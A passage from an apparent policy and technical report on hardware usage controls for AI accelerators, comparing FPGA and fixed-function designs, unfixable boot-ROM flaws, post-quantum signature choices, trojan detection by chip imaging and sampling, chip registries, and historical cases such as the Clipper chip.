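The strength of a usage control would depend largely on which functions were in fixed wiring and which were in the FPGA block. If fixed wiring enforced a maximum that no licence can exceed, like the one in *Resourced Authority*, an attacker with a stolen bitstream key could loosen the rules only up to that maximum. If the whole control were in the FPGA block, the ASIC around it would add little protection.

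The area penalty also limits how widely designers could use such blocks. The 10,000 security blocks of Petrie's off-switch would take up about 17.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5% if they were built from FPGA logic, which needs 35 times the area. They would also slow down the data paths they sit in. Embedded FPGA logic therefore suits a single central checker better than an off-switch with thousands of parts.

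A design can also start on an FPGA and move to fixed-function silicon later. Huang hopes that outside reviewers will examine Precursor's design for a few years before anyone manufactures it as a cheaper and faster ASIC. A regulator could likewise start with a monitor on an FPGA and make its circuit permanent only after several parties had tested it in use. But Huang cautions that a custom ASIC brings back the problem of verifying what the factory made.

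### Comparison by threat

An FPGA is a weaker base than fixed-function silicon if the owner wants to remove the control, but a stronger one if the factory might sabotage it or the designer has made a mistake. It offers no general advantage against physical attack. Huang estimates that once a well-equipped laboratory has studied a chip model, reading the stored keys from each further device costs tens of thousands of dollars. He applies this estimate to nearly all permanent storage.

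In the table, "FPGA" means the usual reloadable kind, and "hybrid" means an ASIC that contains a block of FPGA logic.

| Threat | ASIC with a fixed-function control | FPGA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner tries to replace the control without opening the chip | Impossible for the wired part | Possible if bitstream protection fails | Possible only for the FPGA block |
| Someone steals the key that signs updates | Wired logic stays as it is | The thief can replace the whole control | The thief can change the FPGA block but not the wired limits |
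| The owner attacks the chip physically | Keys and checks are exposed | The same, and the bitstream is a further target | The same as for an FPGA |
| The factory inserts a trojan | The factory has the design and can aim at the control | Hard to aim at the control, but the fixed configuration circuit is exposed | Hard to aim at the FPGA block, but the wired part is exposed |
| The designer hides a backdoor | Inspectors must compare the design with the physical chip | Inspectors can rebuild the bitstream, but must trust the fixed parts | Each part needs its own method |
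| The control's logic contains a mistake | Permanent in chips already sold | A new bitstream can correct it, if the owner installs it | Correctable only in the FPGA block |
| The circuit that checks updates contains a mistake | Firmware is exposed, but not the wired control | The whole control is exposed until someone replaces the chip | The FPGA block is exposed until someone replaces the chip |
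| The owner disconnects the control | Hardest if the control is spread through the AI chip | Easier, because the FPGA is usually a separate component | Hard, because the control is on the AI chip |

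## What happens when a flaw or a broken cipher is found after fabrication?

A chipmaker that finds a mistake in a fixed-function circuit can correct the design, pay for new masks and sell corrected chips. But neither the chipmaker nor an attacker can change the wiring of chips already sold. Zhao and Lie see some benefit in this, because designers tend to be more cautious when they know a defect will be hard to fix after sale.

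A permanent mistake in a usage control can harm the regulator or the chips' owners. If the circuit accepts licences it should refuse, the regulator loses control of every chip with that design. A flaw in the US government's Clipper encryption chip of the 1990s similarly let users escape its built-in government access. If the circuit refuses valid licences, owners lose the use of their machines.

### Start-up code that nobody can correct

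In April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, someone with physical access could use the flaw to run unverified code.

By July, new consoles were reportedly leaving the factory without the flaw, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) quotes Ars Technica's explanation that Nintendo could apply the correction fairly easily while building a console, but could not load it onto the tens of millions already sold.

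Cisco, which also used the Tegra X1 in some products, was able to protect existing devices with software updates that permanently disabled the feature through which an attacker could reach the flaw (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code stayed in the chip. Cisco's customers had good reason to install the update, unlike the many Switch owners who wanted to run their own software. The buyer of an AI chip with a usage control might also see no reason to install such an update.

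In September 2019 a researcher published a way to exploit the start-up code in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion documented the flaw for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of security flaws. They knew of no practical solution, and only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

The harm to phone users was limited because an attacker needed physical access to the phone, any changes disappeared at the next restart, and the attack did not expose data protected by the owner's PIN. These limits would do little to protect a usage control, because the chip's owner always has physical access and can repeat the attack after each restart.

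Apple's A12 was the first generation without that flaw, but it had another. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed a permanent flaw in the start-up process of the A12 and A13. Chips from the A14 onwards appear to be safe from it. The first iPhones with the earlier flaw went on sale in 2011 and the first with the later one in 2018, so each flaw took nearly eight years to become public. A few years without a disclosed flaw are therefore weak evidence that a permanent circuit is sound.

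### What a silicon revision repairs

Raspberry Pi, for example, used new masks to correct the RP2350, the subject of the hacking challenge. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced the corrected version in mid-2025, not quite a year after the original went on sale. The company changed only some of the metal wiring layers and left the transistors as they were. Engineers call this a metal spin, and it is cheaper than a new design.

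The A4 revision fixed four of the five weaknesses that the challenge and the company's own evaluators had exposed. Three of those four were in the permanent start-up code and one was in the circuitry around the antifuse memory. The fifth remains, and lets a well-equipped laboratory partly read the antifuses. Raspberry Pi planned to advise customers on storing secrets in a way that limits the damage.

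Raspberry Pi stopped making the old version, A2, and withdrew unsold chips from distributors. It had already sold more than half a million of its own boards, and other companies had built the chip into their products. The chips already sold keep all five weaknesses, two of which could be fixed only with a new chip. One customer commented under the announcement that a reseller intended to sell its remaining A2 boards before offering the new ones.

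An RP2350 costs about a dollar, but AI accelerators are far more expensive to replace. If a faulty usage control were in 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $3 billion, and the owners would gain only a working restriction. A regulator would have to decide in advance who pays, or accept that nobody will replace the chips early.

### How long faulty AI chips would matter

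Without a recall, the regulator has to wait for faulty chips to become outdated. Petrie and Aarne estimated how long a new hardware feature would take to spread through frontier AI development, and the same sum gives a rough idea for a correction:

- time to change all leading chip designs: 1 to 4 years
- time for older chips to lose their value for frontier development: 2.7 to 3.9 years
- total: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst

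If a chipmaker had started work in December 2026, the faulty chips would have stopped mattering for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034. This period is counted from the start of the chipmaker's work, so any years in which nobody has noticed the flaw add to the delay.

Both figures are uncertain. Petrie and Aarne call the first a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. The second comes from Epoch AI's data on how quickly new chips have outnumbered old ones, and it would grow if companies bought chips more slowly. Ansari, drawing on the CNAS report, gives 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering and another 4 years for it to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

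A small correction could take much less time than a new feature, as the RP2350 shows, but that shortens only the wait for a corrected chip. Owners would have no reason to switch to a corrected chip that is no faster than the faulty one, so the faulty chips would lose their value only as faster generations arrived.

### Why nobody can swap a wired signature scheme

Cryptography can fail even when the circuit contains no mistake. Each signature scheme relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. The main design of Petrie's off-switch uses a scheme called ECDSA. Anyone who found a fast solution to the problem behind ECDSA could forge the regulator's signature on licences, and the chips would accept them.

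Such an attack would cost almost nothing per chip. All chips with the same public key would accept licences signed with the same private key, so an attacker would have to calculate that key only once. Nobody would have to open a chip, so inspectors would find no signs of tampering.

Ordinary software can recover from a broken cipher through an update. A browser maker, for example, can send out a new version that uses a different algorithm. Engineers call this ability cryptographic agility. A fixed-function circuit lacks it because the scheme determines the wiring. An ECDSA circuit does arithmetic on points of a particular curve, using numbers of a set length. A different scheme needs different arithmetic and often much longer keys and signatures, so the old circuit cannot run it.

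A wired key is just as hard to replace. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that a maker cannot revoke a compromised key if the root of trust is unchangeable. It cites Siemens' S7-1500 industrial controllers, which all contained the same cryptographic material. Someone who exploited one controller's security chip could produce altered firmware that every controller in the product line would accept.

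Licence signatures have one advantage over encryption, because old licences are worthless to a thief. Old encrypted messages may still be valuable, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting them, which means they could read them later if the encryption fails (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A signature scheme has to stay secure only while the chips are worth controlling, though that could still be the case a decade after designers choose the scheme.

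### Migration deadlines and the events of late 2026

A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA and most other widely used public-key schemes. Governments therefore want users to move to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers.

The nearest deadline for moving to quantum-resistant algorithms is 1 January 2027, set by CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency wants operators to migrate faster ahead of that date. Earlier civilian timetables were slower. NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would disallow ECDSA after 2035, and in March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also set 2035 as the target for completing migration. An AI chip designed in 2026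 could still be in use in the early 2030s, so relying on ECDSA alone for a new control would be risky.

The obvious replacement is less settled than it was. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the two main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, belong to the same mathematical family. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

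On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system.

The attack is a method for a quantum computer, and it solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, though still faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an exponential 2ⁿ comes to about 10³⁰¹ steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial, n to the power log₂ n, comes to about 10³⁰. (These formulas illustrate the two kinds of growth and are not the running time of Anthropic's method.)

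In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

That advice makes sense for systems that can change algorithms again if the attack improves, which a chip with ML-DSA in its wiring could not do.

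On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately and remove several unapproved encryption methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's lattice results.

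Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call for a faster transition. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly.

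The US government has not disclosed which systems the discoveries affect, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. An engineer choosing a signature scheme for mask ROM in December 2026 therefore could not know whether ECDSA was affected, and might get little public warning about the next discovery.

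### Proving a circuit correct before manufacture

Formal verification before ordering the masks can reduce the risk of permanent mistakes. It proves mathematically that the design meets a written specification for every possible input, and a computer program checks each step of the proof. Testing can only sample a circuit's behaviour. For example, the random number in each of Petrie's security blocks has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

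Such proofs become harder as a design grows, so they suit small fixed circuits such as the signature check in a security block. Formal verification can also help with permanent start-up code. The flaw in the Tegra X1 was a buffer overflow, a common error in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, and a proof can rule out such errors.

A proof covers only what its specification describes. The 2026 Apple flaw combined a problem in a USB controller with a weakness in how Apple's start-up code configured the chip, so someone who verified each part separately could have missed it. Proofs about a chip's logic also assume that the transistors behave as intended, so flawless logic would not rule out a laser attack like the one in the RP2350 challenge.

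Nor would a proof that a block performs the ECDSA check perfectly help if someone broke ECDSA itself.

Formal verification could come to take less work. The proofs in Anthropic's lattice papers passed Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and AI systems that can write such proofs might also help verify circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* contains no formal proof of its security block, although a block of that size would be a reasonable candidate for one.

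### Several algorithms on one chip

Petrie's mixture of block designs is also meant to protect against the failure of any one cryptographic scheme. Blocks that used the broken scheme would accept forged licences, but the others would still stop the chip. He wants some blocks to use quantum-resistant public-key schemes, but considers these too new to rely on alone, which is one reason he includes blocks with shared secret keys.

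The mixture helps only if the algorithms are unlikely to fail together. Two lattice schemes would be a poor pair after November 2026. Bureaucracy Times reports that the non-lattice backup for key exchange is still unfinished, but a licence check needs signatures. NIST has had a non-lattice signature standard, SLH-DSA, since 2024. It relies on hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint, but its signatures are large. The table uses the smallest signatures in NIST's 2024 post-quantum standards and ECDSA with a common 256-bit curve. It assumes each of 10,000 blocks on a chip receives its own licence.

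| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Size of one signature | Signatures for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 0.64 megabytes |
| ML-DSA | Lattices | 2,420 bytes | 24 megabytes |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | 79 megabytes |

A data centre could easily receive 79 megabytes per chip every few days. Fitting the new checks into the blocks may be harder. Petrie's size estimate assumes ECDSA, and he gives no estimate for a quantum-resistant public-key version.

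Using several algorithms also makes the control more fragile, because the authoriser needs a private key for each scheme, and losing any one of them could stop every chip that depends on it.

### Spare keys in fuses

A chip can also hold several public keys from the start, with fuses to retire a key if someone steals the matching private key. This would address the theft problem in Petrie's main design. Chipmakers already use similar arrangements for secure boot.

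Spare keys do not help if the cryptographic scheme itself breaks, because they all use that scheme. The number of spares is also fixed at manufacture. Revoking a stolen key requires someone to blow a fuse on each chip, usually in a building that the owner controls, and an owner who has obtained the key would prefer to keep using it. Petrie notes that writing antifuses depends on an outside voltage source, which an attacker might be able to disable.

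Anyone who could retire all of a chip's keys could disable it permanently, so the command to retire keys would need protection at least as strong as that of the licences. Putting the signature check in embedded FPGA logic would make it possible to change the algorithm as well as the key, but would also give attackers a way to replace the check.

### Relying on short hardware lifetimes

AI chips become outdated quickly, which limits the damage from a permanent flaw. If a flaw took eight years to come to light, as Apple's did, most of the affected accelerators would have lost their value for frontier development by then. Most other products with unrepairable security circuits, such as cars and industrial controllers, do not become outdated as quickly.

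A flaw may be found in a chip's first year, and AI tools are speeding up the search for flaws. Old accelerators can still run models after newer ones have taken over frontier training. Petrie and Aarne wanted their design ready by 2027 because they expect that developers may still be using data centres built between 2025 and 2030 after that period ends.

Short chip lifetimes also help only if the next generation uses a different circuit. The flaw disclosed in Apple's chips in 2019 affected seven generations, from the A5 to the A11. Chip designers reuse parts that have worked before, and they would be especially likely to keep a small, formally verified licence check. If its signature scheme later failed, several generations of chips could lose their protection at once.

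## How can anyone check that a chip is the one that was designed?

Formal verification can show that a design is correct, but not that the factory made that design. If someone alters the design files or the masks before production, the change becomes as permanent as the rest of the wiring. An altered usage control might accept licences that the regulator never signed, and no update could correct it.

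A regulator who relies on a control in the silicon has four different problems to consider:

- Hardware trojans: someone makes a hidden malicious change to the chip during design or manufacture. The chip still comes from the right factory with the right markings.
- Counterfeits: the chip is not what its label claims.
- Early diversion: a genuine accelerator leaves the supply chain before anyone fits its control.
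- Uncontrolled hardware: the chip's maker never included a control.

On-chip measures cannot help with chips that are built without them. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, most of them in countries allied with the United States, dominate chip design, fabrication and manufacturing equipment. Rules for those companies would cover many of the most capable chips. But a state with its own chip industry could make accelerators without the control, and other governments would have to find these through inspections or intelligence.

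### Why a control on the same die is harder to leave out

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. If the Guarantee Processor is on the accelerator's main die, the same masks print both, so nobody can divert finished accelerators that lack the control. Petrie and Aarne give this as an advantage over a separate component, which someone has to attach later. A factory could still leave the control off the die, but it would need different masks.

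Shared masks would also help against unrecorded production, because any extra AI chips a factory secretly made with the standard masks would contain the control too. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes investigating a failed batch of products by opening memory cards that were all supposedly the same brand and model. Their contents varied widely, and he suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs.

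The control would also stay with a chip that someone smuggles after sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to buy 2,400 AI chips, put them in a data centre there to deceive inspectors, and later sent them to China. An off-switch on the die would still have required licences after the move, but the smuggler could have tried to remove an add-on board before it.

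Petrie and Aarne expect outsiders to have difficulty auditing a control spread deeply through an accelerator. They suggest putting the control in a dedicated block whose design the maker can publish. Petrie's off-switch instead uses thousands of scattered blocks.

### What ordinary checks miss

Factories that buy chips mostly judge them by their printed markings and the finish of the package, as Huang explains in Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Counterfeiters often get details such as the font wrong, but if they don't, the buyer may learn that the chips are counterfeit only when products fail.

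*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) reports that most organisations that buy chips rely on quick tests of whether the chip works. This is because thorough examination takes special facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, and some methods destroy the chip.

Such tests can catch a crude counterfeit, but a trojan may do nothing unusual until a rare condition occurs. Chipmakers also build test circuits into chips to find manufacturing defects. Huang warns that these circuits alone cannot show that a chip has not been tampered with, because a maliciously modified chip could behave correctly only during testing.

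### Comparing chips with their design files

A more direct check is to photograph the circuits and compare the images with the design. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips from different manufacturing generations. Chipmakers name these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser chips.

One team member had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the researchers had both the chips and the original design files. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so he changed the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. In four, the chip had a logic cell (a ready-made block of a few transistors) where the file showed only filler. In the other six, it had a different cell from the one in the file.

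The rest of the team did not know what had changed or where. They removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the file. The table combines Puschner and colleagues' results for added and replaced cells.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
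| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one per 6,600. That is few enough for a person to check by hand. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the densest of the four.

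The experiment did not show whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method of comparison. The new method found all 24 replaced cells but raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip. The software ran on a laptop, and each chip generation needed two to four hours of manual review.

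But Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look the same in the images. Their measure failed on five pairs of cells at 28 nm, one pair each at 90 nm and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. Better microscopes alone would therefore not solve the problem, and the researchers expect it to get worse in denser generations. They designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of a small processor that would give every program full privileges without the alteration showing in the images.

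Designers can make any substitution visible by avoiding cells that look alike before the chip is manufactured. In a 28 nm test design, this increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. A regulator could reasonably require it for a usage control.

Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that nobody can fit a trojan into it. In a contest at the 7 nm generation, four teams totalling 23 designers defended layouts against three attackers. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports that even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses, so carefully laid-out chips still need inspection.

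Comparing a chip with its design file also assumes that the file can be trusted. If the designer put a backdoor in the file, the chip would still match it.

### Imaging at the scale of AI chips

AI accelerators come from generations below 7 nm, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, and they are much larger than the chips in these experiments. Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip. A leading AI chip measures roughly 800 square millimetres, so at the same speed:

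- 36 ÷ 0.96 = 37.5 hours per square millimetre
- 800 × 37.5 = 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years with one microscope

Microscopes built for chip imaging could speed up inspection, but smaller features need more detailed images, which take longer. Inspectors could save time by photographing only the usage control, but they might miss a change elsewhere on the chip that lets the owner bypass the control.

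X-rays can show a chip's layers in three dimensions without stripping them away. In 2024, researchers in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to map a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation. But according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, they imaged a sample less than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, which they had cut out of the chip. An 800-square-millimetre chip has about 40 million times the area of that sample.

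Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that the scan took 40 hours and that a stronger beam could in theory cut this to one hour. The Swiss group has also imaged part of a 16 nm chip without cutting out a separate sample, at a coarser resolution of about 19 nanometres. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) consider the ability to image intact dies a particular advantage of X-rays, though electron microscopes can resolve finer details (*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

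The Swiss images depend on a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building. Smaller laboratory equipment is improving but is still far from what AI chips would need. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes scanning about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours. An earlier detector took about 240 hours to scan the same region.

Huang's infrared method is much faster and cheaper but shows less detail. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip that is already on its circuit board. His automated version scans a whole chip in minutes. How much an inspector can learn depends on the generation:

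- At 130 nm, the images may be good enough to count the individual logic gates.
- At 22 nm, they limit hidden extra logic to a couple of dozen flip-flops (one-bit storage cells).
- In the most advanced generations, Huang expects to detect only additions of hundreds of gates, and only with the help of carefully designed electrical tests.

In May 2026 Huang applied the method to the memory on his own 22 nm chip, the Baochip-1x. According to Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), the number of memory blocks visible in the images matched the published source code. He could not rule out a few dozen extra bytes, but without the images someone could have hidden several kilobytes.

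On an AI accelerator, infrared images might show that a large block was missing or was next to an unexpected block. They would not show a change to a few gates in a licence check. A cooler or a protective enclosure would also cover the side of the chip that the camera has to image.

Some changes are hard to detect with any of these methods. A trojan might alter only the doping, the traces of other elements that give transistors their electrical properties. Huang considers such changes invisible to most forms of inspection by electron microscope, X-ray or infrared. Dorschel and colleagues say special electron-microscope techniques can reveal them, but expect these to be costly and difficult to use across a whole die.

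### How many chips to examine

Because electron microscopy destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* recommends combining microscopy with a cut-and-choose protocol, in which the inspector takes apart a random selection of chips and accepts the rest if those pass.

Suppose someone has altered a fraction f of the chips. A chip chosen at random is unaltered with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all unaltered with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

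1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For the same chance, they would need to examine about 30 chips if 10% were altered, and about 3,000 if 0.1% were. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of chips, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

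Sampling suits rules against large-scale evasion. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. In a country with a million chips, 10,000 would be 1%, so a sample of 300 would probably reveal an alteration on that scale. If a spy needed only one altered chip in the million, the same sample would have a 0.03% chance of including it.

Three hundred accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, a small sum compared with the value of a million chips. Examining them would be a greater obstacle, because at the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would need about 1,000 years to photograph 300 complete AI chips.

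The formula holds only if inspectors never miss an alteration. If they detect an altered chip with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ. With d at 50%, they would need to examine about 600 chips instead of 300. If the alteration does not show up in the images, d is zero, and even examining every chip would not reveal it. Cells that look alike could hide an alteration in this way, so avoiding them at the design stage may help more than examining a larger sample.

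A trojan in the masks appears in every chip made with them, so f is 100%, and one chip is enough if the inspectors examine it perfectly. They could then spend months on a few chips instead of a short time on each of several hundred. They would still need some random sampling, in case the factory used different masks for part of the production.

Inspectors also have to choose which chips to check, from the stock that the owner will actually use. Huang points out that most inspection methods leave a gap between checking and use, because they either examine other chips from the same batch or send the chip to a distant laboratory. Someone could swap or alter the chip after the check, so seals and the enclosures that guard against physical attack would have to protect it during that gap.

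### Published designs and several manufacturers

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for backdoors the designer added, and gives inspectors a file to compare with their images of the chip. For example, Halfacree reports in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Opens Crowdfunding for the Radically Open Dabao Baochip-1x* that most of the source for the Baochip-1x's computing logic is public, and that the chip's package is designed for infrared inspection. Buyers still have to trust the parts that are not public.

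An AI chip company is unlikely to publish the design of a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think a Guarantee Processor could be open without revealing trade secrets, because it can be small and separate from the accelerator's own logic. If the processor controls the accelerator's data path, as they prefer, inspectors would have to confirm that no data can bypass it, but they would not have to trust the accelerator's internal operation. The regular structure of FPGAs could make inspection easier.

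Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying Guarantee Processors from several manufacturers and running the same instructions on all of them. With three processors, the device could follow whichever answer at least two agreed on, so a single dishonest manufacturer could not change the result. This would not help if two manufacturers colluded, or if all three used a design with the same backdoor. Petrie and Aarne add that extra processors may increase the risk that someone uses one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator.

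This idea would be much harder to apply to a control on the accelerator's die, because very few factories can make such advanced chips. A separate monitor could use an older generation that more countries can manufacture. Huang expects 22 nm and 28 nm chips to be fast enough for circuits that store and use important keys, and these chips are also much easier to inspect.

### Device identities and registries

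A maker can fuse a private key into a chip and vouch for the matching public key, which lets others check the chip's identity, as in attestation. A counterfeiter without a genuine key could not imitate the chip. Huang notes that many ordinary microcontrollers have electronic serial numbers, but that buyers usually have no easy way to check them with the maker.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists proposals to identify chips by their unique physical variations and record each step they take through the supply chain on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to rewrite. This could let a customer confirm that the chip they receive is the one that left the factory, but not that the factory made it correctly, since a chip with a trojan can still have a valid identity.

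A registry would list each chip's identity with its owner and location. CNAS reports that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who has AI chips after export. If owners had to answer regular challenges, a regulator could notice when a chip went missing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. In the Malaysian case, regular checks like these might have revealed the move that a single visit missed.

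A regulator cannot use a registry to find a chip that nobody entered in it. To guard against unrecorded chips, the regulator would have to compare the factory's output with the registry, or rely on a control that stops unlicensed chips from working.

### What rival states could prove to each other

Suppose a company in one state designs AI chips and a rival state buys them under a treaty. The buyer may fear a backdoor that could spy on its work or switch off its chips. It may also suspect that the seller's own chips are exempt from the rules. The seller wants to know that the buyer has not replaced or modified the control.

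The table shows who could rely on each method.

| Method | What it can prove | To whom | To a state that distrusts the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published design | Reviewers found no backdoor in the intended circuit | Anyone able to review it | Nothing about the finished chips |
| Images of a random sample | Altered chips are probably rare, if the images would show the alteration | Whoever chooses the chips and runs the microscope | Useful if the state does both itself |
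| Processors from several manufacturers | No single manufacturer can change the result | Anyone who believes that most of them are honest | Useful if the state trusts at least two of three |
| Device identity | The chip holds a key that the maker vouches for | Anyone who trusts the maker and its handling of keys | Little, because a chip with a trojan can have a valid key |
| Registry | Listed chips are still where their owners report them | A regulator who can challenge or visit them | Nothing about how the factory made the chips |

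A state that distrusts the foundry would want to do its own review of the design, pick chips at random and photograph them in its own laboratory. It would need the seller's design files and considerable expertise. To check for an exemption, its inspectors would also have to choose chips from the seller's data centres.

Petrie and Aarne warn that there may be no organisation that all parties to an international agreement would trust to look closely at their AI programmes. Inspecting unused chips is less intrusive, because they contain no models or training data. The main design of Petrie's off-switch also contains no secret that an inspector could steal. A monitor that signs reports, by contrast, needs a private key, so the parties would also have to agree on how each monitor gets its key and who witnesses the process.

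The states would have to choose between putting the control on the accelerator's die and putting it in a separate monitor from an older generation. A control on the die is difficult to leave out, but none of the published experiments has checked a complete chip of that size and density. Both sides could inspect a separate monitor much more thoroughly, but they would then need to keep verifying that every accelerator has one and cannot work without it.

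## What have governments and chipmakers asked of such controls so far?

The US government tried to build a policy into a sealed chip in 1993, and chipmakers have since restricted their own products to protect sales or to comply with export law. By December 2026, Congress was preparing to regulate the security of exported AI chips through a bill that companies could satisfy without adding new circuits.

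### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left the US government a way to listen. The National Security Agency had designed it because officials feared that strong encryption would make wiretaps useless.

Each chip contained its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury Department. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key in encrypted form. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid block.

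Clipper was a usage control because it provided encryption only if the government could get the key. This condition had to be enforced in hardware because users of a software version could have deleted the code that sent the block. The NSA also wanted to keep the cipher, Skipjack, secret. The manufacturer built the chip to resist reverse engineering and loaded the keys in a secure facility.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the protocol that let users keep the encryption but block the government's access. Nobody appears to have publicly extracted the Skipjack algorithm from a chip before the NSA declassified it in 1998, so the hardware may well have been more secure than the protocol.

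Clipper failed mostly for commercial and political reasons. Private buyers could choose other products, and few wanted a telephone that the government could tap. Strong encryption software without government access was already available. Customers abroad had even less reason to trust a US agency with their keys, and most outside experts could not examine Clipper's cipher because it was secret. Civil liberties groups and technology companies campaigned against the plan, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

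An AI accelerator is harder to replace than an encrypted telephone, so buyers might put up with a control they dislike. Buyers would become less likely to do so as rival chips without the control improved.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia responded with a limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale that February. The limiter roughly halved the card's Ethereum mining speed and did not affect games.

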